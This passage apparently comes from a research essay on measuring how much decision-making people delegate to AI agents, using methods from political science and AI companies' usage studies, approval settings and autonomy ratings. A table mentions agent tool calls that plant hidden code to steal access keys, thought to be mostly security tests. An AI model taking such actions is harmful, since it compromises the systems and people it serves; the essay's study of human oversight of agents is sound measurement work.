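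The written scoring rules, or *rubric*, have to stay fixed as well. If the rubric begins to count an automatic check as human approval, scores will fall even with the same model. An open-weight model is a good scorer because researchers can store a copy that no company can alter or withdraw. But a frozen model may misread tools that did not exist when its developers trained it, and testing it on email sorters from 2026 will show little about how well it scores the agents of 2030. Researchers would have to add new human-rated cases regularly and keep the old ones.

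Small linking errors also build up. If each change of model adds a random error of 0.01, nine changes produce a typical error of 0.03 in the comparison between the first and last years. Keeping the original records would let researchers rescore the whole period with one model, but privacy rules may require providers to delete them.

### Joining series from different providers

Suppose provider A rates its agents' average discretion at 40 in 2026 and 44 in 2027, then stops publishing. Provider B uses a stricter scale and reports 20, 24 and 30 for 2026 to 2028. Averaging the available ratings for each year gives 30, 34 and 30. The average falls in 2028 only because A stopped publishing.

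The political scientist James Stimson had the same problem with opinion polls. He wanted a yearly measure of how liberal the American public was, but pollsters ask different questions in different years. *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion* (Stimson, 2017) uses 154 questions over 65 years, and about 67% of the combinations of question and year have no data.

Stimson's solution is to compare each question only with itself. Provider A's figure rose by a factor of 1.10 from 2026 to 2027 and B's by 1.20, for an average of 1.15. B's then rose by a factor of 1.25. Starting from 100, the joined series is 100, 115 and 144. Stimson's full method works through the years forwards and backwards, averages the two results and smooths them. It gives more weight to questions that move closely with the overall series. In a test with artificial data, the results had a correlation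 of at least 0.98 with the true pattern.

The method rests on several assumptions that are less safe for AI agents than for polls:

- The scores need a true zero. Lowering both of A's figures by 20 points would change its rise from 1.10 to 1.20.
- Each provider must keep its definitions and sampling the same. A provider that changes them has started a new series.
- The providers' figures must reflect one common trend. Stimson (2012), in *On the Meaning & Measurement of Mood*, found two dimensions even in American policy opinion, and coding agents could gain freedom while medical agents lose it.
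- Real changes must be fairly gradual, or smoothing will blur them. A provider can change the default permissions of millions of agents in one update.

The weighting creates another problem, because a provider whose figures move differently from the rest gets less influence, however many important agents it serves. The joined series would therefore describe the movement that providers share rather than a society's average discretion. The weights are also unreliable when data are scarce. In Stimson's example of polls on Donald Trump's approval, a pollster with only two polls gets a perfect correlation, because two points always lie on a straight line. An AI provider with only two annual reports could seem perfectly reliable for the same reason.

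*Estimating the Political Center* (McGann 2014) offers an alternative based on the item-response model, which Clinton and Lapinski used to rate laws. It estimates how widely opinions are spread as well as where their centre lies, and it includes tests of its assumptions. The spread would be useful for measuring discretion because averages hide extremes. But neither method can recover data from the missing providers, and both would need many more series than AI companies now publish. It would be better if all providers scored a common set of deployments, because researchers could then put the levels on one scale as well as the changes.

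### Proposals for sharing the data

The American government has begun to ask companies for usage data to track how businesses use AI and what that means for jobs. According to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026), acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said in August that his department had signed agreements with many technology companies. He named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data, and said the department would publish the findings.

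The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill that Senators Warner and Budd introduced in April, would create a standard system for voluntary reporting. Companies could submit aggregate figures on the tasks people use AI for, by region, age group and period. These figures would not cover permissions, approval rules or spending limits, so even full participation would reveal little about how much discretion agents have. The bill also excludes systems that a company makes mainly for its own internal use and data that it cannot share under customer contracts, which could leave out many of the agents with the widest powers.

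Voluntary reporting introduces its own bias. The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that companies may decline to share data when AI affects their workforce in sensitive ways. Companies that give agents unusual freedom might have similar reasons to withhold data.

Other proposals would improve the sampling frame but wouldn't measure discretion. Brookings' *Counting AI* suggests an index that converts every provider's usage into standard token units and breaks it down by industry and region. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* calls for agreements with leading developers on anonymous usage statistics that researchers could link to wages and hiring. Goldschlag also wants standardised usage data from large AI companies, and proposes matching their customer records to government records of businesses. This matching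 would be especially useful for sampling because it would show which industries and sizes of firm the providers' lists leave out, so that researchers could adjust for them.

Statistical agencies may not need to see the underlying records. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes systems from OpenMined that let outside researchers analyse a company's user logs while protecting the data. OpenMined is also helping the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy analyse their data jointly. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) proposes that firms run the analysis on their own computers and share only combined results, again dropping groups that are too small.

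A discretion index could use the same approach. Each provider would score a sample inside its own systems, then release two sums for each kind of agent, Σ wᵢdᵢ ÷ πᵢ and Σ wᵢ ÷ πᵢ. A statistical agency could add these sums across providers and divide the first total by the second to get average discretion. Rare uses could drop out of the index if providers applied the privacy rule before sharing their sums. For example, if the rule requires at least ten customers, and three providers with no customers in common each have four whose agents control dams, every provider would drop the group. If a secure system added the sums first and applied the rule afterwards, the group would have twelve customers and stay in the index.

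## What AI companies' usage records show about single actions and decisions

Anthropic already does part of the work that a discretion index would require of AI providers. In February 2026 it published ratings of about a million individual agent actions, and in June it published a count of who made the decisions in about 400,000 coding sessions. Neither study produces a discretion score, but they are the closest counterparts so far to Epstein and O'Halloran's coding of laws.

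### Rating a million actions

For the February study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. Claude read each call with the instructions and conversation that led up to it, then rated it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that nothing bad would happen if the action went wrong, and a 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means that the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one means that it is operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. The table shows some of the groups at the extremes.

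| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are running | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

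Some of these actions may not be real. Anthropic believes that many of the thefts are security tests, and it can't tell whether anyone executed the trades.

These scores could not serve as a measure of discretion. The agent that checks computer systems scores slightly higher on autonomy than the trading agent, but a discretion index would have to rank the trading agent higher, because it chooses what to buy and when, while the checking agent has almost nothing to decide.

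Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgment to score actions from 1 to 10, without defining what each level means. Claude can take account of circumstances that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but without definitions, a score of 8 has no fixed meaning. Anthropic therefore uses the scores to compare actions and warns against interpreting a single score in absolute terms.

Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, so an average over all the calls would mostly reflect programmers' agents.

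### How often a person is involved

Claude also judged which controls applied to each call. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve some actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Of the actions, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

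Like the finding that more than 99% of major laws delegate something, the 80% figure doesn't measure degree. An agent that cannot open one folder counts as having a safeguard, and so does an agent that needs approval for everything it does.

The 73% figure is probably too high, and Anthropic calls it an upper bound. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, the "no person involved" labels were nearly always right, but some of the "person involved" labels were wrong. For example, an agent that moderates messages reads text written by people, but nobody is steering it. If one in ten of the "person involved" labels were wrong, the true figure would be about 66%.

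The 73% figure is an upper bound only on the human involvement that Anthropic can see. Anthropic acknowledges that it would miss any checks that a customer's employees make on an agent's work afterwards in their own software. If those checks were counted, the true share could be above 73%.

Human involvement also varies with the complexity of the task. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that people can't practically approve every step of a long task, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who supervise less closely. A change in the mix of tasks can therefore change the overall figure even if human involvement at each level of complexity stays the same. If complex calls grew from half of the total to 80%, and the rest were simple,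 the overall figure would fall from 77% to 71%.

The irreversible actions are few, but they could dominate an index weighted by stakes, as the electricity grid decisions did in the earlier example. If each irreversible action counted a thousand times as much as an ordinary call, together they would make up 89% of the total weight.

### What users of Claude Code permit

Anthropic measured the length of each *turn* in Claude Code, the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

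Turn length is a poor measure of discretion, because a model with the same permissions finishes sooner if it is faster or divides the work among several helpers.

Approval settings are better evidence of how much discretion users give an agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so they don't show that society as a whole loosened its rules.

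Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but counting interruptions as vetoes would be a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone.

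A fall in interventions is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have trusted Claude with more, or Claude may have needed less correction.

Figures from August 2026 measure permissions more directly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets Claude run some shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice. Counting rules alone would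 miss this, because a rule that allows only Python looks narrow but permits almost everything.

When Claude asks permission to take a single action, users approve 97% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is a more informative figure. People seem to control what Claude sets out to do more closely than how it does it.

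On August 14, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Claude returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change.

The change makes it hard to continue any series on automatic approval. For people who used to approve each action themselves, auto mode increases delegation, since Claude and the automated check can now do most things without a person. For people with very broad rules, it can be stricter, because auto mode sets those rules aside and checks the commands anyway. A statistician who defined "full automatic approval" as having no checks would record a fall as users left that setting, even though many others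 stopped approving anything by hand in the same weeks. To continue the series, statisticians would have to record who or what approves each action and separate approval by people from approval by software.

### Counting who decides

In the June study, Anthropic counted decisions instead of rating them. A Claude model with written instructions read each session's transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It separated *planning* decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from *execution* decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run), and assigned each one to the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

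The procedure closely resembles the one that produces the delegation ratio.

| Step | Epstein and O'Halloran | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a unit | A major law | A coding session |
| List its parts | Major provisions, from a published summary | Meaningful decisions, from the transcript |
| Judge each part | Does it give the executive authority over policy? | Did the user or Claude decide? |
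| Divide | Delegating provisions ÷ all provisions | Claude's decisions ÷ all decisions of that type |
| Allow for limits | Look for fourteen kinds | No equivalent |

The counterpart of the delegation ratio is about 0.3 for planning and 0.8 for execution. Because these figures come from counts, researchers can safely average them, unlike the autonomy ratings.

A law grants authority in advance, whereas a transcript records what people and agents did. If a user switches off every permission prompt but still dictates each step, Claude's share of the decisions will be low even though it was free to do almost anything. The share can also overstate Claude's discretion. When a user has to approve each command, Claude can get credit for choosing a command that won't run until a person agrees. Because there is no equivalent of the constraint ratio, the 0.8 for execution mixes decisions that Claude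 could carry out alone with decisions that it could only propose.

Counting who made the final choice in planning misses the influence of whoever wrote the options. When Claude stopped work on its own in the February data, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A user who picks one has presumably made a planning decision, but Claude wrote the list. This is the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe.

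Anthropic can check the classifier against the number of actions Claude takes after each user prompt, which does not depend on anyone's judgment about who decided. Claude takes about ten actions per prompt on average. The average is about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The two measures agree, though part of the agreement may be automatic, because a user who writes less leaves fewer decisions in the transcript.

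The number of actions per prompt would be a poor index of discretion on its own because it depends heavily on who is using the product. Sessions with expert users averaged twelve actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. When Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, months, occupations and models, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with about 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41%, far less than the raw gap of 140%.

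### What counts as one decision

Epstein and O'Halloran's coders took their denominator, the number of provisions in each law, from *Congressional Quarterly*, which had divided the laws into provisions for readers with no interest in measuring delegation. In Anthropic's study, the classifier that assigns the decisions also lists them, and the list affects the result.

Suppose a user made seven of the ten planning decisions in a session and Claude made three, so Claude's share is 30%. If the classifier described Claude's decisions in more detail and counted each as two, Claude's share would rise to six out of thirteen, or 46%, even though the session was the same. A new version of the classifier could easily change the results for a whole year of data in this way.

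Planning and execution decisions also have to be measured separately. In a task with five planning and fifteen execution decisions, the study's average shares imply that Claude would make 67.5% of all decisions. If the next year's tasks were longer, with 45 execution decisions each, Claude's overall share would rise to 75%, even though its share of each kind of decision had not changed. Longer laws create a similar false trend in the constraint ratio.

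The classifier's accuracy is hard to know. Anthropic compared its labels for the type of work with automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. But those records can't show whose idea a change was. The classifiers' labels match those of a stronger reference model in most sessions, which is not a demanding standard. Comparison with human labels may not resolve the uncertainty either, as Anthropic notes that some sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct.

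One remedy would be a fixed checklist for each kind of work. For coding, it might include who set the goal, who chose the approach, who decided the work was finished, and who decided to release it. The classifier would answer the same questions about every session, so the denominator would stay fixed. The checklist would miss decisions peculiar to one session, just as the list of fourteen limits misses unusual clauses in a law, but it would produce a much better time series.

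The study leaves out automated runs, such as a script that gives Claude Code one prompt every night, and including them could change these averages a great deal. If automated runs were 40% of all sessions and Claude made 90% of the planning decisions in them, its average share of planning decisions would be 54% instead of 30%. Automated runs could also involve very little discretion, if whoever wrote the script settled every step in advance. Anthropic calls non-interactive use a substantial share of activity and wants to develop a way to measure it. It also excluded use through third-party editors and development kits, where it does not see whole sessions.

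### Records from other companies

OpenAI has published comparable data on its coding agent, Codex. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used a language model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026.

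People are clearly handing over larger jobs, but the size of the rise is hard to interpret because the measure counts users who send at least one large request, and people who send more requests are more likely to do that. If one request in a hundred is large, a user who sends two a month has a 2% chance of being counted, and a user who sends thirty has a 26% chance. Measuring the share of all requests that are large would avoid this problem, but it would still measure the size of the job and not the agent's discretion, since an eight-hour task can come with ten pages of instructions.

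The study's other measures have similar limits, since none of them shows who made or approved a decision. In one week in June, 28.6% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more agents at the same time at least once, while about two-thirds of users at other organisations never ran two. Nobody can watch five agents closely, so this is indirect evidence of loose supervision at OpenAI. The share of weekly users who used *skills*, which are saved instructions that an agent can reuse, rose from 5.4% in March to 26.6% in June. Johnston and colleagues see this as a step towards handing over more work, but a skill that sets out a company's procedure in detail may leave the agent less to decide.

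*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Perplexity, a company that makes AI search tools, to compare its agent, Computer, with its ordinary search product in cases where users began with nearly identical requests. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, and the search product for 33 seconds. An article of the same title by Yang, the lead researcher, adds that Computer asked for the user's approval in 24.2% of sessions, and that users stopped it in 3.7% of sessions, compared with 3.4% for search.

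The approval figure is the closest thing in these records to one of Epstein and O'Halloran's limits, but the records don't show how many sessions involved an important action. In the other 75.8% of sessions, Computer may have been free to take important actions without approval, or it may never have tried to do anything that required approval. Yang interprets the low rate of stops as a sign that users largely trust the agent to finish, but some users may have been doing something else while it worked.

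The stops also aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, which are a share of turns. If users interrupt 5% of turns, each independently of the others, and a session has four turns, about 19% of sessions will contain an interruption. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), Perplexity's earlier study of its web-browsing agent, drew on hundreds of millions of interactions, but it examined who uses the agent, how intensively and for what.

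Records of tool downloads cover agents from many companies. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. Over 16 months, tools that can change something, rather than only read information, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. This is good evidence that developers are giving agents more powers. Downloads are weak evidence of use, though, because one copy of a tool might run a million times and another never. Like a delegation ratio without a constraint ratio, they also don't show how agents are restricted, since a firm can install a payment tool and require a person to approve every payment.

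Public code on the hosting site GitHub shows even less about how much authority agents have. Anthropic cites a study of 128,000 public projects that found signs of coding agents, such as a label naming an agent as co-author, in an estimated 16 to 23% of them by the end of October 2025. These signs show that an agent took part, but a person may have dictated or reviewed every line.

### Building a score from these records

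Researchers could combine such records by sorting sessions into levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A user who must approve the important actions in a session might count as an approver, and one who is never asked for approval and sends no further messages would count as an observer. The levels are easy to understand, and researchers could report the share of sessions at each one. But the levels are only a ranking, so averaging them would bring back the problem of unequal steps.

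A count would combine Anthropic's two kinds of evidence more directly:

discretion = decisions the agent made and could carry out without a person's approval ÷ all decisions

Suppose an agent makes 3 of a session's 10 planning decisions and 24 of its 30 execution decisions, and a person has to approve 2 of the 3 and 7 of the 24. The score is the share of all decisions that the agent makes without needing approval, which is 1 ÷ 10 = 0.10 for planning and 17 ÷ 30 = 0.57 for execution. As in Epstein and O'Halloran's index, where limits reduce what a law delegates, approval requirements lower the score, but here each limit affects only the score for the decisions it covers.

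Like the delegation and constraint ratios, this score cannot be calculated from separate averages. If agents made 80% of execution decisions, and 50% of execution decisions took effect without a person's approval, the share that meets both conditions could be from 30% to 50%. Anthropic has the transcripts and permission settings for Claude Code, so it could record whether each decision met both conditions and publish the share that did.

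To study agents that other companies build on its API, Anthropic would need those companies' help. A company could label each request with an anonymous number for the deployment and a code for who must approve the action. The number would let researchers group requests by deployment, and the code would let them see approval rules that are now in the company's own software. Companies have little reason to add these labels unless doing so is easy, and they might overstate how closely they supervise their agents.

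Even then, the score would cover only decisions that came up in the sampled sessions. An agent that could delete a company's database, but had no reason to during those sessions, would get the same score as one that couldn't. Researchers would have to read the agent's settings as well as its history to detect the difference.

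## What repeated usage reports show about change over time

Most of the usage figures so far come from one-time company studies. To find a trend, researchers have to ask the same questions about the same products repeatedly. The longest public record of this kind is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of six reports, begun in February 2025, on how people use Claude.

A Claude model assigns each sampled conversation to one of five patterns. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a *feedback loop*, the user hands over the task but gives Claude feedback as needed. Anthropic calls both patterns *automated*. It calls the other three *augmented*. In these, the user works through a task with Claude, asks for an explanation or has Claude check the user's work. Since the November 2025 data, Claude has also rated how much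 decision-making the user leaves to it, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). This scale is separate from the 1-to-10 autonomy ratings of tool calls.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares the samples up to August 2025. The next *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a November sample, and Anthropic (2026) adds one from February. The table's percentages are for Claude.ai, the consumer chat product.

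| Data from | Products covered | Directive | Automated | Autonomy (1 to 5) | Changes in method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Claude.ai | 27% | 41% | – | First sample |
| March 2025 | Claude.ai | – | Less than augmented | – | Sonnet 3.7 classifies |
| August 2025 | Claude.ai, API | 39% | 49% | – | Sonnet 4 classifies; API added |
| November 2025 | Claude.ai, API | 32% | 45% | 3.38 | Sonnet 4.5 classifies; autonomy rating added |
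| February 2026 | Claude.ai, API | 29 to 38% | 44% | 3.41 | Newer occupational codes |
| Spring 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code, API | – | – | 0.37 higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork | Continuous sampling |

The autonomy scores come from PPC Land's reporting. The range for February comes from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), which summarizes the report's tables. It gives a directive share of 38.1% for people who had signed up in the previous six months and 29.4% for everyone else, so the overall share must be between those figures.

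In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the index still showed June 26 as its last update. The company's newer economic research, such as an analysis of 207,000 research sessions by scientists, is separate from the series.

### How much of the trend comes from the classifier

In September 2025, Appel and colleagues interpreted a rise in the share of directive conversations from 27% to 39% as a sign that users were trusting Claude with more. By November the share had fallen to 32%. In their January report, they suggested that new features, such as memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude instead of handing tasks over. They still saw an underlying trend towards automation, but thought the August figure of 39% had exaggerated it.

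Changes of classifier may explain much of the August peak. Sonnet 4 labelled 49% of the August conversations as automated, but the older Sonnet 3.7 labelled 45% of the same conversations as automated when Anthropic reran them. This four-point difference is as large as the fall from August to November, when Anthropic changed the classifier again. With the older model's figure for August, the series would run 41%, 45%, 45% and 44%, with no August peak. This isn't a properly corrected series, because other models rated the later samples, but the changes in it are no larger than the effect of changing the classifier.

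The rise up to August was probably real, though smaller than the headline figure. Directive conversations also increased under Sonnet 3.7 across a wide range of occupations, so a shift towards easily delegated work does not explain the rise.

The first sample may also have covered a narrower range of conversations. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Deep Ganguli, who led Anthropic's societal impacts team, said the company had kept only conversations about work. By November 2025, 54% of the conversations in the sample were personal or for coursework. If the 27% describes only work conversations, some of the later rise could come from including other conversations.

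By re-rating the August data, Anthropic created an overlap between two classifiers, and every report should include one.

### Why automation fell while autonomy rose

Between November and February, the automated share on Claude.ai fell by one point while the autonomy score rose from 3.38 to 3.41. Both measures come from the same conversations, but the automated share depends on how much the user and Claude go back and forth, while the autonomy score depends on how much the user leaves for Claude to decide.

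Appel and colleagues give the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is automated but leaves Claude little to decide. Conversely, if someone asks Claude to plan a week in Portugal and then requests changes over ten rounds, the conversation is augmented, even though Claude chose the towns, the hotels and the order of the trip.

The gap between automation and autonomy is much wider in the API data. In November, about three-quarters of API interactions were automated, compared with less than half on Claude.ai, but API requests scored lower on autonomy at every level of task complexity. One common use was sorting emails into predefined categories, which Claude can do with no person involved and almost nothing to decide. The API's scores may also be lower because each record contains only one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. A request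 to open a file scores low even if the whole session leaves Claude a great deal to decide.

The shift between patterns is too small to explain the rise in the autonomy score by itself. If one conversation in a hundred changed from automated to augmented, augmented conversations would have to score about three points higher to raise the average by 0.03, and the whole scale spans only four points. Either users left Claude slightly more to decide within each pattern, they brought more open-ended tasks, or the way conversations were rated changed. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because each sample has about a million conversations.

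The autonomy score is the more useful measure for a discretion index, because a decision matters more than the number of messages around it. But the score does not record what Claude had permission to do.

### What happened when coding left the chat window

In August 2025, 77% of API use was automated. Anthropic reports that this share had "decreased sharply" by February. The drop seems odd at first, because the same report describes coding as moving from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated use through the API.

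A change in the mix of API traffic could explain the fall in the automated share. The API sample includes requests from Claude Code, which had grown to a large share of the total. As a hypothetical example, suppose 80% of other API requests look automated but only 50% of Claude Code's do, because many come from the middle of a session and contain earlier corrections. If Claude Code grew from 10% to 50% of requests, the automated share would fall from 77% to 65% without any customer supervising Claude more closely. PPC Land also attributes the fall to how workflows are classified, but gives no evidence.

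The move also affects the figures for Claude.ai. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. In a hypothetical set of 100 chat conversations, 40 are about coding and score 3.5 for autonomy, and the other 60 score 3.3, so the average is 3.38. If half of the coding conversations then move to Claude Code and score 4.0 there, the chat average falls to 3.35, but the average for all 100 conversations rises to 3.48. Anyone who followed only the chat product would wrongly conclude that people had begun to delegate less.

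Coding also produces more records after it moves from chat to Claude Code, which splits a job into smaller API calls. Anthropic labels each call as a separate task, so a bug that once took one conversation to fix might now produce thirty records under several labels. A rise in coding records can therefore mean that people delegated more work, or only that the software divided the same work more finely. Spreading one job across several labels also hides how concentrated the work is. Coding's share of API traffic grew, but the share of the ten most common tasks rose only from 32% to 33%.

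For Claude Code, Anthropic could repair this break by grouping the calls into sessions.

### One week in February

Until 2026, each report relied on about a week of data. A full week includes both weekdays and weekends, which matters because personal use of chat and Cowork is much higher at weekends. But a single week can't capture seasonal changes. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February. It fell by 12 points in countries where most students were on holiday and by only 5 points where school was in session, so school holidays explain much of the apparent change.

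Since the June report, Anthropic has sampled conversations every day. The daily data show that a single week can be misleading. On April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample from mid-April would have suggested that people had suddenly started delegating their finances to Claude.

Continuous sampling is a clear improvement, but it creates another break in the series. Anthropic could bridge it by comparing the earlier samples with new data from the same weeks in November and February. This would also remove most seasonal effects.

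New users also changed the results. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements appeared around the time of the February sample and brought in many people who had never used Claude. The share of personal conversations rose from 35% to 42%. Tasks typical of newer users included writing haikus and checking sports scores, while longer-standing users were more likely to bring AI research or manuscript revisions.

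The average wage attached to tasks on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 an hour in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. Anthropic's report defines a task's wage as the average wage of American workers who do it, although PPC Land described it as the median. All the wages come from one table for May 2024, so the fall reflects a change in the mix of tasks, not lower pay. Anthropic attributes the fall mostly to an increase in simple factual questions, and also to coding work moving off Claude.ai.

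More than two-thirds of the decline, however, came before the Super Bowl advertisements, so they cannot explain most of it. Business Data Solutions reports that the average had already dropped to $48.30 by November. In the API, the average rose slightly, from $50.50 in August 2025 to $50.70 in February.

In a series weighted by economic value, new users who ask about the weather can lower the average even while the total value of delegated work rises.

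### Separating the same work from different work

The best comparison in the series is in the June report, and it is between products rather than dates. Anthropic used the same 1-to-5 autonomy scale for Claude Code and for chat and Cowork, an agent that can work on files like Claude Code but is meant for people who don't program. Anthropic sorted the conversations by what Claude produced, such as a translation, a website or a presentation.

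Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on autonomy on average. About two-thirds of the gap, or 0.25 points, arose because people left Claude more to decide for the same kind of output. The other 0.12 points or so arose because people used Claude Code for a different mix of outputs. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown.

People make similar requests for blog posts and articles in Claude Code as in chat and Cowork, but the median conversation for this work takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session contains one prompt from a person.

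The choice of model explains only part of the gap. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models at the time, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic looked only at conversations with the less capable Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That is plausible, but people who like to delegate may also be more likely to choose Claude Code, so moving a cautious user to Claude Code might have a smaller effect than the gap suggests.

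This calculation is a good model for measuring a society over time because researchers could use it to compare two years instead of two products, as long as the same classifier rated both samples.

The series also has to follow work from one product to another. Suppose a fifth of all conversations move from chat to Claude Code, and users give Claude 0.25 points more discretion there on the same kind of work. The average across both products would rise by 0.05, which is more than the rise on Claude.ai between November and February. Separate series for each product might show no change, because the increase happens when people switch.

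The split depends on the categories, though. "Website" covers both a page for a birthday party and an online shop. If people build larger sites in Claude Code, some of the two-thirds that Anthropic counts as further delegation of the same work is different work. Calculating the 0.37 also requires treating the steps on the rating scale as equal.

### Do experienced users delegate more or less?

In Anthropic's own studies, experience appears to make chat users more involved and coding users less involved. On Claude.ai, people who signed up at least six months earlier are 8.7 percentage points less likely to have a directive conversation. In Claude Code, experienced users are about twice as likely as beginners to approve every action automatically.

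The directive share and the approval rate measure different things. A user can stop approving each command and still discuss the plan with Claude for an hour. Experienced Claude Code users do something like this, since they also interrupt Claude more often. Someone who types one question into Claude.ai has a directive conversation but only gives Claude permission to answer. Users of each product are quite possibly learning to spend less time on permissions and more on the substance of the work.

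Heavy users of agents may move in the same direction because they lack time to review all the work. Even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Approving each step would add to that time.

Some of the gap on Claude.ai probably comes from the kind of task, since newer users ask more questions that need only one answer, such as last night's score. When Anthropic compared newer and longer-standing users on the same narrow tasks, the longer-standing users still had a conversation success rate about three points higher. The same comparison for directive conversations would show whether experience changes how people delegate or mainly which tasks they bring to Claude.

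The autonomy scores suggest that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Longer-standing users delegate less in how they converse with Claude, but they leave it almost as much to decide as newer users do (3.40 compared with 3.42).

These comparisons also don't follow individuals over time. People who tried Claude a year ago and gave up are missing from the data, and early users may always have worked differently from those who joined later. To find out whether experience itself changes how people delegate, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first week, including those who leave.

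### From one company's customers to a society

The index covers Claude conversations worldwide, and Claude's users differ from the general population in ways that affect how much they delegate. For the June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their Claude sessions. About 30% of these users worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The automated share of women's sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's, even after Anthropic accounted for occupation.

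If women made up half of this sample and kept the same habits, the average automated share would be about 2.8 points lower. The whole rise on Claude.ai from January 2025 to February 2026 was three points, so a change in who uses Claude could produce or hide a trend of that size.

Average delegation worldwide also depends on how use is divided among countries. Appel and colleagues found that in countries where people use Claude more, they tend to automate less and leave it fewer decisions. If Claude spreads quickly in countries that now use it little, the worldwide average could rise even if people in every country delegate exactly as before. Anthropic publishes country figures for Claude.ai, so researchers could build a separate chat series for the United States, which accounted for 21.6% of Claude.ai use in August 2025. But in September 2025 Anthropic had no country breakdown for the API,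 where businesses run much of their automated work.

The coverage has other gaps. In November 2025, the Claude.ai sample included the Free, Pro and Max plans, which are mostly for individuals. The API sample included only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so it left out Claude use through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. If a bank moved its agents from Anthropic's API to Amazon's, they would no longer appear in the index, even if they kept the same powers.

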